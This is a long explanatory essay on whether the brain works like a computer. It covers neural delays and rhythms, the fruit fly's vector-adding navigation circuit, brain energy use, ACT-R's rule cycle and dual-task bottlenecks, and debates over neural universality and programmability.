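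A spike travels at less than a metre a second in thin, uninsulated axons and at several tens of metres a second in thick, insulated ones. At 5 metres a second, it takes 20 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres of brain, about as long as a typical membrane takes to lose most of its charge. If the brain ran on a common clock, each step would have to be long enough for the slowest connection, as Végh notes of clocked machines in general, and every other element would sit idle until the next tick. With steps of 25 milliseconds, 20 for travel and 5 for the cell, the brain could fit only 20 steps into half a second, instead of 100 steps of 5 milliseconds each.

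Nobody has found a clock in the brain that times its operations as a computer's clock does. Such a clock would have to reach the whole brain and stop cells from responding between ticks, but their input can arrive at any time. A small group of cells deep in the brain keeps time for sleep and waking, but its cycle lasts a day and does not time individual operations.

Neural circuits have no clock to keep delays from affecting the result, so delays become part of what a circuit computes, as in the last section's example of three spikes meeting at one cell. Delays also produce rhythms. A group of excitatory cells can drive inhibitory cells that silence the group a few milliseconds later. The inhibition then fades and the excitatory cells start firing again. In simple models of delayed feedback, one full cycle lasts two to four times the delay, so a delay of 8 milliseconds gives a rhythm of about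 31 to 63 cycles a second. Longer axons or slower synapses would slow the rhythm even if the connections stayed the same.

### Brain rhythms as a clock or a computer

Rhythms like these are easy to record, and Earl Miller, a neuroscientist at MIT, thinks they carry out much of the brain's computation. In a lecture to the Society for Neuroscience in November 2025, summarised by MIT's Picower Institute, where he has his laboratory, he proposed that thought and consciousness come from waves of electrical activity that travel across the cortex and perform analog computations as they meet.

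Two waves of the same frequency add up to a third, whose size depends on their timing. If their amplitudes are *a* and *b* and one runs ahead of the other by an angle δ (a full cycle is 360°), the amplitude of the sum is

√(*a*² + *b*² + 2*ab* cos δ)

Waves of amplitude 3 and 4 combine into a wave of amplitude 7 when they are in step, 1 when they are opposed and 5 when they are a quarter of a cycle apart. Shifting their relative timing changes this amplitude smoothly, without changing any synapse. Miller considers this an advantage because synapses change too slowly to explain how people switch between tasks from moment to moment.

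The main evidence concerns two frequency bands. In Miller's experiments, slower waves of about 15 to 35 cycles a second carry signals about goals and rules, while faster gamma waves, at 35 to 60, accompany incoming sensory information. When the slower waves weaken in a patch of cortex, gamma activity there can rise, and the animal can use the information held there. Miller compares the slower waves to a stencil. Miller's laboratory has also found that anaesthetics upset the balance between the two bands and push waves out of phase.

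Miller also suggests that travelling waves could provide a clock for computation, but some of the laboratory's own findings count against a single clock. The strongest frequency within each band rises steadily from the back of the brain to the front, and the deep and shallow layers of cortex favour different bands. At best the brain would have many local clocks running at different rates, and even these may not be steady. In 2010 Supratim Ray and John Maunsell found that the gamma rhythm in the visual cortex of monkeys speeded up as the contrast of a picture increased. When the contrast varied across the picture, groups of cells less than half a millimetre apart ran at different frequencies. In 2011 Samuel Burns, Dajun Xing and Robert Shapley compared gamma activity in the same region with random noise filtered to leave mainly gamma frequencies. They could not distinguish the two, which implies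 that the gamma activity was too irregular to keep time.

The claim that waves compute is harder to test. Many cells firing together produce a wave whether or not anything uses it. The sum of two waves is a computation only if cells respond to it. Miller argues that they do, partly because electric fields can influence nearby neurons directly. Anaesthesia is weak evidence for this, since the drugs change firing and synapses as well as waves. A better test would shift the timing of the waves while leaving the cells' firing rates alone, and look for a change in behaviour. In its own account, the Picower Institute acknowledges that the proposal is "by no means fully proved".

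### A fly that adds arrows

Two research groups have found a circuit in fruit flies that adds waves. Each wave is a pattern across a row of cells, so it has a shape in space rather than in time.

The fly needs the circuit because it doesn't always travel the way it faces. Wind, for example, can push it sideways in flight. The fly senses with its eyes and legs how it is moving relative to its body, but to remember a route it has to know its direction of travel relative to the outside world. The central complex, a structure in the middle of the insect brain, contains EPG cells, which work as a compass. A bump of activity among them moves as the fly turns, and its position represents the direction the fly is facing.

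Lyu, Abbott and Maimon (2022), in *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation*, found that the circuit represents an arrow as a wave across a row of cells. Each cell's place in the row corresponds to an angle. The height of the wave gives the arrow's length, and the position of its peak gives the arrow's direction. To add two arrows, the circuit adds their waves cell by cell.

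Eight cells spaced 45° apart can represent an arrow of length 3 at 0° with one pattern of activity and an arrow of length 4 at 90° with another. The activity of the cell at angle *x* is 3 cos *x* in the first pattern and 4 cos(*x* − 90°) in the second. A cell cannot fire fewer than zero spikes, so a negative number means that it is less active than average.

| Cell's angle | First pattern | Second pattern | Sum |
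|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 45° | 2.12 | 2.83 | 4.95 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 135° | −2.12 | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| 180° | −3.00 | 0.00 | −3.00 |
| 225° | −2.12 | −2.83 | −4.95 |
| 270° | 0.00 | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| 315° | 2.12 | −2.83 | −0.71 |

The last column is a wave, 5 cos(*x* − 53.1°). Its height is 5 because √(3² + 4²) = 5, and it peaks at 53.1° because the tangent of that angle is 4/3. This height and angle are the length and direction of the arrow formed by drawing the other two end to end. The circuit produces this wave with eight cells that each add two inputs, without computing squares, roots or tangents.

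No cell sits at 53°, and the most active one, at 45°, is 8° off. Its activity of 4.95 would be the same if the combined arrow had a length of 7 and pointed at 90°, so that value alone cannot distinguish the two cases. The pattern across many cells represents a quantity that no single cell does, which neuroscientists call population coding.

To read the pattern, an observer can draw an arrow for each of the eight cells, pointing at the cell's angle and as long as its activity, and then add the arrows. Here they add up to 12 in the 0° direction and 16 in the 90° direction, so the total again points at 53.1°. Its length is 20, and dividing that by 4, half the number of cells, gives 5. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* uses this method to find a bump's position across 16 segments of the central complex. The fly itself need not calculate the position, because later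 cells can use the whole pattern.

### From the body's directions to the world's

The real circuit adds four arrows. Two types of cell, PFNd and PFNv, carry them, with one group of each type in each half of the brain. PFNd cells respond most when the fly moves forward and to one side, and PFNv cells when it moves backward and to one side. In an idealised version, the four groups respond most to movement at 45° and 135° to the left and right of where the head points.

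Suppose a fly faces east, a bearing of 90°, and the wind carries it directly to its right, which is south. The movement has a component of 0.71 along the forward-right axis and 0.71 along the backward-right axis, and the other two groups stay silent. The compass turns these axes with the fly, so the forward-right axis points at 90° + 45° = 135° in the world and the backward-right axis at 90° + 135° = 225°. Two arrows of length 0.71 at 135° and 225° add up to an arrow of length 1 at 180°, due south.

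Lu, Behbahani and colleagues, in *Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space*, recorded the voltage inside single PFNd cells, which combine the compass and movement signals, while flies walked on a floating ball. A cell's firing rate rose roughly in line with the fly's speed in the cell's preferred direction, and it rose more steeply when the fly also faced the cell's preferred heading. The cell in effect multiplies the two signals, so the compass sets where in the row a group's wave peaks and the movement sets its height.

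The angles of 45° and 135° are built into the fly's wiring. The width of the next structure, the fan-shaped body, represents a full circle. PFN axons arrive there about an eighth of that width, or 45°, to one side of where the compass signal would put them. They contact 19 hΔB cells, whose output ends lie half the width, or 180°, from their dendrites. PFNv cells contact the dendrites, so their pattern shifts by another 180° and comes out at 135° on the other side. A program would load the number 45 from memory, but in the fly the angle is the distance between two sets of synapses.

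The hΔB cells add the four patterns. Lu, in *Changing Frames of Reference in the Fly*, gives the example of a cell that is active when the fly walks forward facing south or backward facing north, since it travels south in both cases. A computer with the two angles in registers would get the same result with one add instruction and store it in one register.

Lyu and colleagues tested this mainly in flies that flew on a tether in front of a screen. They had modified the flies so that active cells glowed under a microscope. Moving dots on the screen gave the fly the impression of travelling in one of six directions relative to its body, and the gap between the hΔB bump and the compass bump matched that direction. A model that added the four waves, using the amplitudes they had measured in PFN cells, predicted the position of the hΔB bump with no adjustable numbers.

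The team then altered the arrows one group at a time. For technical reasons, they measured the result in PFR cells, which get much of their input from hΔB cells.

- When they blocked the output of the compass cells, a bump still formed but no longer followed landmarks.
- When they made the backward-pointing PFNv cells harder to excite, the bump lined up more closely with the direction the fly was facing.
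- When they shut down a source of inhibition to PFNv cells, which lengthened the backward arrows, the bump moved to roughly the opposite side from the compass.
- When they weakened the forward-pointing PFNd cells, it also moved to the opposite side.

Lu and colleagues tested how this affects behaviour. They put flies in a dark, ring-shaped channel and used light to activate their sugar-sensing cells whenever they entered one zone. After the activation stopped, ordinary flies wandered off but later came back and searched around the right spot. Flies with weakened PFNd cells also searched, but often in the wrong place.

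The evidence is unusually complete for a neural computation, though it has gaps. PFR cells are only a stand-in for the hΔB cells, and Lyu and colleagues left out about 70 per cent of the flies in some of these experiments because they flew poorly. The height of the hΔB wave increased with speed mainly when the fly moved forward, so the circuit represents direction better than length. The two groups also disagree about whether PFNd synapses on the output ends of hΔB cells count for more than those on the dendrites. Lyu and colleagues assume they do, but Lu and colleagues' model made worse predictions when it weighted the two differently.

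Halassa, in *Is the Brain a Computer?*, puts the fly's computation in "fewer than fifty neurons", but the PFNd, PFNv and hΔB cells alone total 79. The circuit is still tiny, and a signal crosses it in two or three synapses, but it is much less flexible than a processor's adder, which can add any two numbers a program supplies. The fly uses other cells for another quantity. *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* reports that a related type, PFNa, does a similar conversion for the direction of a puff of air.

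To find its way home, a fly would also have to add up its movements over time, as the desert ant does. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* compares two kinds of model, one in which the fan-shaped body stores the distance and direction home as a single vector and one in which it stores the vector's components separately. The two 2022 experiments found the signal that such a memory would need as input, but they did not find the memory itself.

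### The energy budget

A human brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the body uses at rest, though Sarpeshkar's estimate is lower, at 12 watts. Twenty watts divided among 86 billion neurons is at most about a quarter of a billionth of a watt each, since supporting cells also use some of the power.

Most of the brain's energy goes to moving charged atoms. Each spike and each active synapse lets some through the cell membrane, and the cell has to pump them back. David Attwell and Simon Laughlin estimated in 2001 that spikes account for 47 per cent of the energy that the grey matter of rodents spends on signalling, and the currents at receiving synapses for 34 per cent. Keeping cells at their resting voltage takes another 13 per cent. In 2021, William Levy and Victoria Calvert divided the human brain's energy use differently. They counted as computation only the currents through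 which a cell combines its inputs, and as communication the energy used to send the result down the axon and release transmitter. They estimated that the cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication. Much of the brain's remaining energy is lost as heat when cells turn sugar into usable fuel, or goes to other parts of the brain and to maintenance.

The two estimates differ widely in the share of energy they assign to the receiving side, partly because they concern different animals and assume different firing rates. In both, sending signals uses more energy than combining them, much as a computer uses more energy to move numbers than to add them.

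Responding slowly saves a neuron energy. The time constant of its membrane is resistance times capacitance, and capacitance hardly varies for a given area of membrane. To respond in 2 milliseconds instead of 20, a cell would therefore need a tenth of the resistance. Ten times as many ions would then leak through the membrane at rest, and the pumps would need ten times as much energy to return them.

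Chips have a comparable trade-off. The power a circuit uses to switch is proportional to its clock rate times the square of its voltage, and a slower circuit can work at a lower voltage. If the voltage could fall in proportion to the clock rate, a circuit at half speed would use an eighth of the power, and two such circuits would do the original work with a quarter of the power. The actual saving is smaller because transistors stop switching reliably if the voltage drops too far, but it is one reason that manufacturers add processor cores instead of raising clock rates. The saving also depends on having work that the two circuits can share, and they can't share a chain of operations in which each needs the previous result.

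Parallel work in the brain is limited too, because cells that share a task have to use energy to send one another spikes. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that spikes use so much energy that the human cortex can probably keep fewer than 1 per cent of its neurons substantially active at once. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so that would be fewer than 160 million.

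## Step-by-step control in whole brains

A brain with billions of cells working at once can still do some things one at a time. To add 27 and 48 without paper, a person works through a series of steps, keeping track of which comes next and holding a partial result in mind. This process is more like the three-instruction program than the activity of any single neuron is. Psychologists have long modelled deliberate thought as a sequence of such steps, and some of their models run in a cycle similar to a computer's instruction cycle.

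### A cycle of rules

The best known of these models is ACT-R, which John Anderson and others developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It is a production system, a model of thinking built from if-then rules called productions. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes a version in which several modules work in parallel. One identifies objects in view, one controls the hands, one retrieves facts from memory and one keeps track of the current goal. Each module puts its result in a buffer, a small store that holds one item at a time.

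The rules respond only to the contents of the buffers. In each cycle, the system compares those contents with the "if" parts of all its rules, picks one rule that fits and carries out its "then" part, which changes a buffer or sends a request to a module. The next cycle starts from the changed buffers. Anderson and colleagues assume that a cycle takes about 50 milliseconds, as several rival production systems do. At 5 milliseconds per neuron, that is long enough for ten neurons to fire in sequence.

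Anderson (1996), in *ACT*, describes what such a model needs for column addition, namely stored facts such as 3 + 4 = 7 and rules that work on one column at a time. Four rules are enough for 27 + 48:

- **A.** If a column is waiting, mark it as started and ask memory for the sum of its digits.
- **B.** If memory returns a sum of 10 or more for the ones column, record its last digit, note a carry and set the tens column waiting.
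- **C.** If memory returns a sum for the tens column and there is a carry, ask memory for that sum plus 1 and cross off the carry.
- **D.** If memory returns a sum for the tens column and there is no carry, record it and stop.

| Cycle | Rule | Goal buffer after the rule | Fact that memory returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | Ones column waiting | |
| 1 | A | Ones column started | 7 + 8 = 15 |
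| 2 | B | Tens column waiting, answer so far 5, carry 1 | |
| 3 | A | Tens column started, answer so far 5, carry 1 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| 4 | C | Tens column started, answer so far 5, no carry | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| 5 | D | Answer 75 | |

The five cycles take 250 milliseconds. The retrievals take longer, and their speed depends on each fact's activation, a number that rises with practice and falls with time. In ACT-R, retrieving a fact takes roughly

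0.35 × e^(−*a*) seconds

where *a* is the amount by which its activation exceeds the threshold for retrieval. If *a* is 1 for all three facts, each takes about 0.13 seconds, and the whole sum takes about 0.64 seconds, not counting the time to read the numbers and say the answer.

### Where the cycle matches a computer's

The buffers are the best match for registers in the brain comparison so far. Rules refer to them by name, and a new item in a buffer replaces the old one. The "then" part of a rule corresponds to execution. Something like decoding happens when rule A, which works for any two digits, is applied to 7 and 8, much as the processor splits 3105 into "add" and "105".

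ACT-R has no program counter, so it fetches its next rule by comparing every rule with the buffers at once. This makes its store of rules a content-addressable memory, like a Hopfield network. The note "tens column waiting, carry 1" keeps track of the current step, as a program counter does in a computer. If a ringing phone replaces that note with another goal, a different rule matches and the person answers the phone.

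When several rules fit, ACT-R picks the one with the highest utility. A rule's utility is its estimated chance of success times the value of the goal, minus its cost. Utilities vary randomly from cycle to cycle. With the usual amount of variation, a rule whose utility is 1 unit higher than that of the only alternative is chosen about 88 per cent of the time. People also vary in how they tackle the same problem, whereas engineers would consider such variation in a processor a fault.

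ACT-R comes closest to a stored program when it models a beginner. Anderson and colleagues had 16 people memorise instructions for identifying aircraft on a simulated radar screen, and they gave the model the same instructions as facts in its memory. General-purpose rules retrieved an instruction, carried it out and retrieved the next. Like a stored-program computer, the model was fetching instructions from a memory that also held data. With practice, it merged pairs of successive rules. For example, a rule that looked up which key saves the result and another that pressed the key became one rule, "to save, press F1", which needed no lookup. In the model, the pause before that last keypress fell from 1.74 seconds to 0.30, and the people sped up in much the same way.

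The models fit well, but they depend on an assumed 50-millisecond cycle that nobody has measured directly. In 1996 Anderson allowed about 100 milliseconds per rule to explain how long students looked at each symbol in an equation.

### Waiting for the first choice

ACT-R can carry out only one rule per cycle, so when two tasks need a rule at the same moment, one must wait. Experiments have found a similar delay in people. A person hears a tone and presses one of two keys to show whether it was high or low, and soon afterwards a second signal calls for a different response. The sooner the second signal comes, the slower the second response, while the first hardly changes. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period, and it can reach several hundred milliseconds, according to *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance*.

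The standard explanation is that people can perceive two signals at once and make two movements at once but can choose only one response at a time. Suppose each task takes 100 milliseconds to perceive, 200 to choose a response and 150 to make it. Alone, the second task takes 450 milliseconds. If its signal comes 50 milliseconds after the first, the person finishes perceiving it 150 milliseconds after the first signal but doesn't finish choosing the first response until 300. This delays the second choice by 150 milliseconds, so the second task takes 600. If the gap between the signals is 200 milliseconds or more, there is no delay.

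The same delays could have other explanations. The two choices might run side by side but slow each other down because they share a limited capacity, as *Investigating differential practice effects on cued task-order coordination and coordination adjustment* (2026) describes. People might also be able to choose in parallel but prefer not to. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* (2025) contrasts this view with the idea of a fixed bottleneck.

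Practice can almost remove the delay. Eric Schumacher and colleagues trained people to name the pitch of a tone aloud and to press a key to show the position of a mark on a screen. After training, the tasks took an average of 445 and 279 milliseconds when done separately, and 456 and 283 milliseconds when both signals came at the same instant.

An ACT-R model reproduces this result, even though it looks like evidence against a bottleneck. People detect the position of the mark sooner than the pitch of the tone, so the two rules seldom compete for the same cycle, and if they did, one would wait at most 50 milliseconds. Eliot Hazeltine and colleagues, who argued against the bottleneck, still found 20 to 40 milliseconds of interference after long practice. Interference that small is hard to use as evidence against either side. Anderson and colleagues concede that ACT-R can't produce zero interference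 and may need direct connections from signal to response that bypass the rules.

Even if the bottleneck is real, finding it does not explain it. *Pseudo-mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* argues that, in hundreds of experiments, researchers have attributed effects to the stage of choosing a response without asking why that stage overloads more easily than others.

### Ten bits a second

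Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measured the limit differently, by estimating how much information a person's behaviour can carry. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. A memory champion took 12.74 seconds to memorise the order of a shuffled pack of cards. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the champion took in 226 bits, or about 18 a second. Estimates for other tasks run from about 5 to about 50 bits a second. The highest are for reading, speech and recognising objects, and the figure for speech ignores some of the redundancy in language.

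The senses take in far more than the typist puts out. Zheng and Meister calculate that one cone, a light-sensitive cell of the eye, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion, more than 100 million times the typist's output. A single cortical neuron that fires a few spikes a second at 2 bits per spike transmits about as much as the typist.

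The figure for the eye is a capacity, the most the cones could transmit if the light varied in the best possible way, whereas the figure for behaviour counts only differences that matter to the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, hitting a different key counts, but hitting the same key harder does not. Britton Sauerbrei (2025), a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the estimate for behaviour "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that including unconscious control of movements such as walking could give much higher rates.

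A system can also do a lot of internal work while producing little output. A chess program that takes a minute to choose among 30 legal moves puts out about 5 bits a minute, or less than a tenth of a bit a second, after billions of operations. If ACT-R's cycle time is right, a person has 20 cycles a second, each applying one rule, to produce 10 bits. That is half a bit per rule, so most rule choices must either be predictable or serve internal steps, such as carrying the 1 when adding.

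For this reason, the figure of 10 bits per second is weaker evidence for serial thought than the refractory period. Zheng and Meister also point out that chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, although considering them in parallel would be a great advantage, and that a person at a party can follow only one conversation at a time.

A shortage of neurons doesn't seem to be why people can follow only one train of thought at a time. A simulated circuit of 2,000 integrate-and-fire cells can reproduce many features of a monkey's simple decisions, and Zheng and Meister calculate that the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies. They suggest that brains evolved to steer a body that can be in only one place, and that thought kept the same limit. That would explain why one train of thought was enough, but not what in the brain prevents more. Meister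 told Scientific American that the inability to think several thoughts at once is "a deep mystery".

### Gates in the basal ganglia

Anderson and colleagues place the choice of rules in the basal ganglia. Much of the cortex sends signals to the striatum, the input region of the basal ganglia. The striatum inhibits the pallidum, the pallidum inhibits the thalamus, and the thalamus excites the cortex. Cells in the pallidum are active by default, so they normally inhibit the thalamus. When a pattern of cortical activity excites particular striatal cells, those cells silence a few pallidal cells, which frees the thalamus to act on one part of the cortex. In ACT-R's terms, the striatum matches rules to buffers, the pallidum selects a rule, and the thalamus carries it out.

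In 2006 Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank modeled this circuit to explain how the brain selects what to keep in mind. In one of their test tasks, a person sees a stream of numbers and letters and must respond to an X that follows an A if the last number was 1, or to a Y that follows a B if it was 2. The person must therefore remember the number while the letters change. In the model, different groups of prefrontal cells hold the number and the letter, and each group has its own gate. The basal ganglia open the letter's gate while keeping the number's gate shut, and they learn when to do this from reward signals carried by dopamine.

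These gates do the job of a register's load signal better than acetylcholine could, because a gate in the basal ganglia could select one group of cells without affecting its neighbours.

Andrea Stocco, Christian Lebiere and Anderson proposed in 2010 that the basal ganglia also route information from one cortical area to another. Rule A needs this routing because it has to pass on whichever two digits are in the column. A circuit that could only link particular digits to their sum, such as 7 and 8 to 15, would have to learn every pair separately. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* compares such routing to a switchboard.

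The anatomy fits these proposals, but it also fits many others. *Exploring the cognitive and motor functions of the basal ganglia* (Helie, Chakravarthy and Moustafa, 2013) compares 19 models that use the same structures for tasks as different as categorizing objects, handwriting and moving the eyes. A circuit that selects among movements would look much like one that selects among rules.

### A Turing machine without a table

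In 2011, Ariel Zylberberg, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues named the general idea the "human Turing machine". Turing's abstract machine reads a symbol, then looks up that symbol and its current state in a table to find what to write, where to move and which state to enter next. In Zylberberg's version, thought also moves from state to state in separate steps, but without a table. At each step, large numbers of neurons work in parallel, and possible next steps compete until one wins. *The effects of Beta-Endorphin* describes the proposal as a machine whose transitions come from a parallel neural network.

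*Iterative free-energy optimization for recurrent neural networks (INFERNO)* shows that simulated neurons can run a process of this kind. A model of the basal ganglia supplies the if-then rules, and a network with loops serves as the tape. The system could step through a sequence of 200 items, but this result comes from a model. Unlike a Turing machine's endless tape, a brain's working memory holds only a few items, so people who carry out a long written program use pencil and paper to store the rest.

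### Fading facts and fixed rules

Human memory is less reliable than a computer's, and ACT-R includes equations for this. Suppose a person has used a fact only once, and a minute later its activation is 1 unit above the threshold for retrieval. After an hour its activation is about 1 unit below the threshold, and the chance of retrieving it has dropped from about 92 to about 7 per cent. Facts also interfere with one another, whereas adding a number to a computer's memory doesn't slow down the retrieval of its neighbours. Peter Pirolli and Anderson had people learn sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". The more sentences mentioned the hippie or the park, the longer people took to recognise any one of them, even after ten days of practice.

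In ACT-R, a partial result is safe as long as it stays in its buffer. But a buffer holds only one item, so a person who thinks about something else halfway through a sum may have to retrieve the carry from long-term memory, with all the risks described above.

Practised rules also differ from instructions in where they are stored. If the basal ganglia do match rules, then "to save, press F1" is stored as the strengths of connections between cortex and striatum. The brain can use such a rule but can't read it as data, copy it or edit one part of it, as a von Neumann machine can with any instruction. In this respect a practised person is a state machine, whose state is the contents of the buffers and whose wiring determines what comes next. Only a beginner who recalls each instruction is running something like a stored program, but the rules that interpret the instructions are still in the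 wiring.

Much thought does not seem to follow rules. Recognising an animal in a photograph takes about 150 milliseconds, only three of ACT-R's cycles, and in ACT-R nearly all of that work happens in the visual module, which uses no rules. *Neural dynamic foundations of a theory of higher cognition* tries to explain even the understanding of phrases without stored symbols, modelling it as continuously changing activity in groups of neurons.

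Memory for patterns provides better evidence for program-like thought. *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* treats a series of high and low tones as a short "mental program", so that AABBAABB becomes "twice: two A, two B". An account of this kind has predicted which sequences people find easy to remember. But the brain may not execute such a compact description step by step, just as a computer can store a compressed picture without running it as a program.

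### What the neurons do during a cycle

Suppose that ACT-R is right and that one striatal cell helps to match rule A. It might receive input from some cortical cells that are active when the goal is to add and from others that are active when a column still has to be added. If the cell reaches threshold only when both groups are active, it fires when the rule's conditions hold. This is an AND operation, which a point neuron can do. The cell has no record of which rule came before or which will follow. A competition among many such cells determines which rule is fetched, and the place in the sum is a pattern of activity in the cortex.

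People can follow instructions one at a time, but this doesn't show that their neurons do. A processor follows instructions, although its individual transistors don't. Engineers arranged those transistors to make a serial machine with a program in its memory, whereas the brain's serial process is slow, uses part of a largely parallel system and mostly runs on rules it can't read.

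## Programs, and whether the brain is a computer

The remaining part of the von Neumann machine is the program, which on the teaching computer was a list of four instructions in memory cells that anyone could overwrite. Changing the second instruction from 3105 to 3104 would have made the same hardware add 35 to itself. A person who recalls memorised instructions one by one does something similar, but no single neuron or small circuit does. People have long disputed whether this stops the brain from being a computer, and much of the dispute concerns mathematical proofs about what networks of neurons can compute.

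### What the universality proofs prove

McCulloch and Pitts showed how to build a network for almost any logical function. Each input pattern that should produce a response gets its own cell. The inputs that are active in the pattern excite that cell, every other input inhibits it, and its threshold is high enough that it fires only when all the excitatory inputs are active. A final cell fires when any of these cells does. In the 10-bit parity task, 512 of the 1,024 patterns have an odd number of active inputs, so 513 cells are enough. The method fails only for functions that require a response when every input is inactive, because these cells cannot fire without excitation.

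McCulloch and Pitts stated, without a proof, that their networks could match a Turing machine if given a tape, and they expected networks without a tape to compute less. *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain* (Piccinini, 2004) corrects the common claim that they proved their networks can compute anything a computer can. The logician Stephen Kleene later proved that the networks are equivalent to finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states.

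Ten cells that are either on or off have 1,024 possible states. Suppose such a network reads a row of a's followed by a row of b's and must report whether the rows are equally long. It needs 1,025 states to distinguish every count from 0 to 1,024 a's, so at least two counts must share a state, and from then on the network can't tell them apart. A laptop would also fail if the rows were long enough, because its memory is finite.

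Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, removed this limit by letting a unit's activity be any fraction between 0 and 1. One unit can then hold a whole string of bits as a number in base 4, with the digit 3 standing for 1 and the digit 1 standing for 0. The string 1, 0, 1 becomes

3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64

To read the first bit, another unit multiplies this number by 4 and subtracts 2, which gives about 1.44. Units limit their output to between 0 and 1, so the result is 1. To delete that bit, the network multiplies the original number by 4 and subtracts 3, which leaves 7/16, the code for 0, 1. Two such strings can represent a Turing machine's tape on either side of the symbol it is reading. Siegelmann and Sontag calculated that 1,058 units are enough for a universal machine, which can run any program. The network's weights stay fixed, and each new program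 enters as activity.

Siegelmann and Sontag's proof needs exact fractions. Each extra bit requires four times the precision, so a string of 100 bits requires a unit to distinguish values that differ by about one part in 10⁶⁰. If noise blurs a unit's activity by 2 per cent of its range, the unit can hold two or three bits. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) proves that simple networks with loops can do no more than finite automata if their precision is limited and they take one step per input. According to *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021), the usual training methods are also unlikely to find weights like Siegelmann and Sontag's.

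In *Neuromorphic Computing is Turing-Complete* (2021), Date, Schuman and colleagues extended the result to networks of spiking cells. They designed circuits for three basic functions, such as adding 1 to a number, and for three ways of combining functions, which together are enough to build every computable function. In the circuit that adds 1, a cell receives the number *x* through one synapse and 1 through another, and sends out *x* + 1. Its spike therefore carries a number, which a real spike does not, though Date and colleagues note that the timing of spikes could encode one. They also assume an unlimited supply of cells, some of which never leak, and they disclaim any broader implications for computing.

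### Two meanings of "computer"

In 2022 Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who work on both neuroscience and AI, used universality to argue that the brain is literally a computer. They noted that computer scientists apply the word to devices that use DNA or quantum states, which work nothing like a laptop but could in theory compute any computable function, given enough time, memory and energy. A thrown ball follows a path that a computable function describes, but computer scientists don't call it a computer because nobody could use it to sort a list.

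Richards and Lillicrap think the brain meets this definition. A person with a pencil and paper can carry out any program, and real neural circuits can presumably do whatever artificial networks can. Outside computer science, though, "computer" usually means something like a von Neumann machine, which works through a program in order and keeps discrete symbols in registers. In that sense brains aren't computers, or even much like them. Richards and Lillicrap conclude that the disagreement is about what the word means, and that researchers should state which meaning they intend.

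Of their two arguments, the one from people working with paper is stronger, because people do carry out programs of all kinds that way. The one from artificial networks shows only that, for each function, some arrangement of cells would compute it, and a brain may have no way of getting into that arrangement.

### Who would write the program

The neuroscientist Romain Brette's main objection to calling the brain a computer concerns programs. In *Brains as Computers* (2022), he asks readers to imagine a huge pile of electronic components. For any computable function, someone could wire the parts into a circuit that computes it, but the pile is not a computer. It would become one if it included machinery that assembled the right circuit from a user's instructions. Brette therefore defines a computer as something programmable, so anyone who calls the brain a computer has to identify its programs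 and explain how something can change them at will.

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield believed that the mind is separate from the brain and programs it. Most neuroscientists reject that view, and some say instead that evolution programmed the brain or that the brain programs itself. In *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt* from his 2026 book, Brette replies that the genome specifies proteins and has no map of the synapses. The genome's size supports this. It has about 3 billion pairs of letters, or 6 billion bits, while the cortex has something like 100 trillion synapses, so there is roughly one bit for every 17,000 synapses. Brette adds that programming means writing instructions with a goal in mind, whereas natural selection acts on random changes.

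Even if evolution counts as a programmer, it produces something like a chip with its job built in, whereas a programmable chip can be given a different job. Learning comes closer to reprogramming, but synapses change according to their own rules. As Brette says, a cat cannot program itself to play chess, though an observer who could rewire its brain at will might make it play.

### A person with a list of instructions

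Suppose someone copies the teaching computer's seven memory cells onto cards and gives them to a volunteer with a sheet explaining the codes. The volunteer follows the instructions and writes 12 on the last card. If the second card reads 3104 instead of 3105, the volunteer writes 70. Nobody has adjusted the volunteer's synapses by hand in either case, and with enough cards and patience the volunteer could carry out any program.

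Brette judges this case differently in his two texts. In 2022 he allowed that an educated person who carries out instructions might "literally and trivially" be a computer, though a cat or a young child would not be. In the 2026 excerpt he writes that a person can't literally be a computer, because people aren't programmable. The earlier view is more convincing, because the volunteer meets Brette's own criterion in the excerpt, which is that a user can give the system instructions that make it behave in a certain way. The word "computer" also originally meant a person who did calculations, and Maley notes that Turing modelled his machine on those workers.

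The cards are comparable to a program even though the volunteer could get bored and stop, since a laptop can also fail to carry out its program if it overheats. The comparison also holds even though the volunteer's ability to read the codes is in the wiring of the brain, because a processor's ability to decode instructions is in its wiring too.

But Brette had a good reason for calling the case trivial. Engineers modelled computers on what people do when they calculate, so it is no surprise that people can do what computers do. His scientific question is whether seeing, deciding and moving also consist of elementary steps like the volunteer's. The card experiment is no evidence either way, because it uses a skill that people learn late and most animals lack.

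### Weights that change as they are used

Brette also argues that the weights in a brain are variables, because they change as part of the same process as the activity. In a model network, the modeller chooses the weights and holds them fixed while the activity changes. The weights are then parameters, which makes it easy to think of them as the program.

A cell with a threshold 25 millivolts above rest and two synapses that each add 15 millivolts fires only when both inputs are active, so it computes AND. Suppose each synapse gains 1 millivolt whenever it helps the cell to fire. After the two inputs have together made the cell fire ten times, each synapse adds 25 millivolts, so either input alone is enough, and the cell computes OR without a programmer having changed it.

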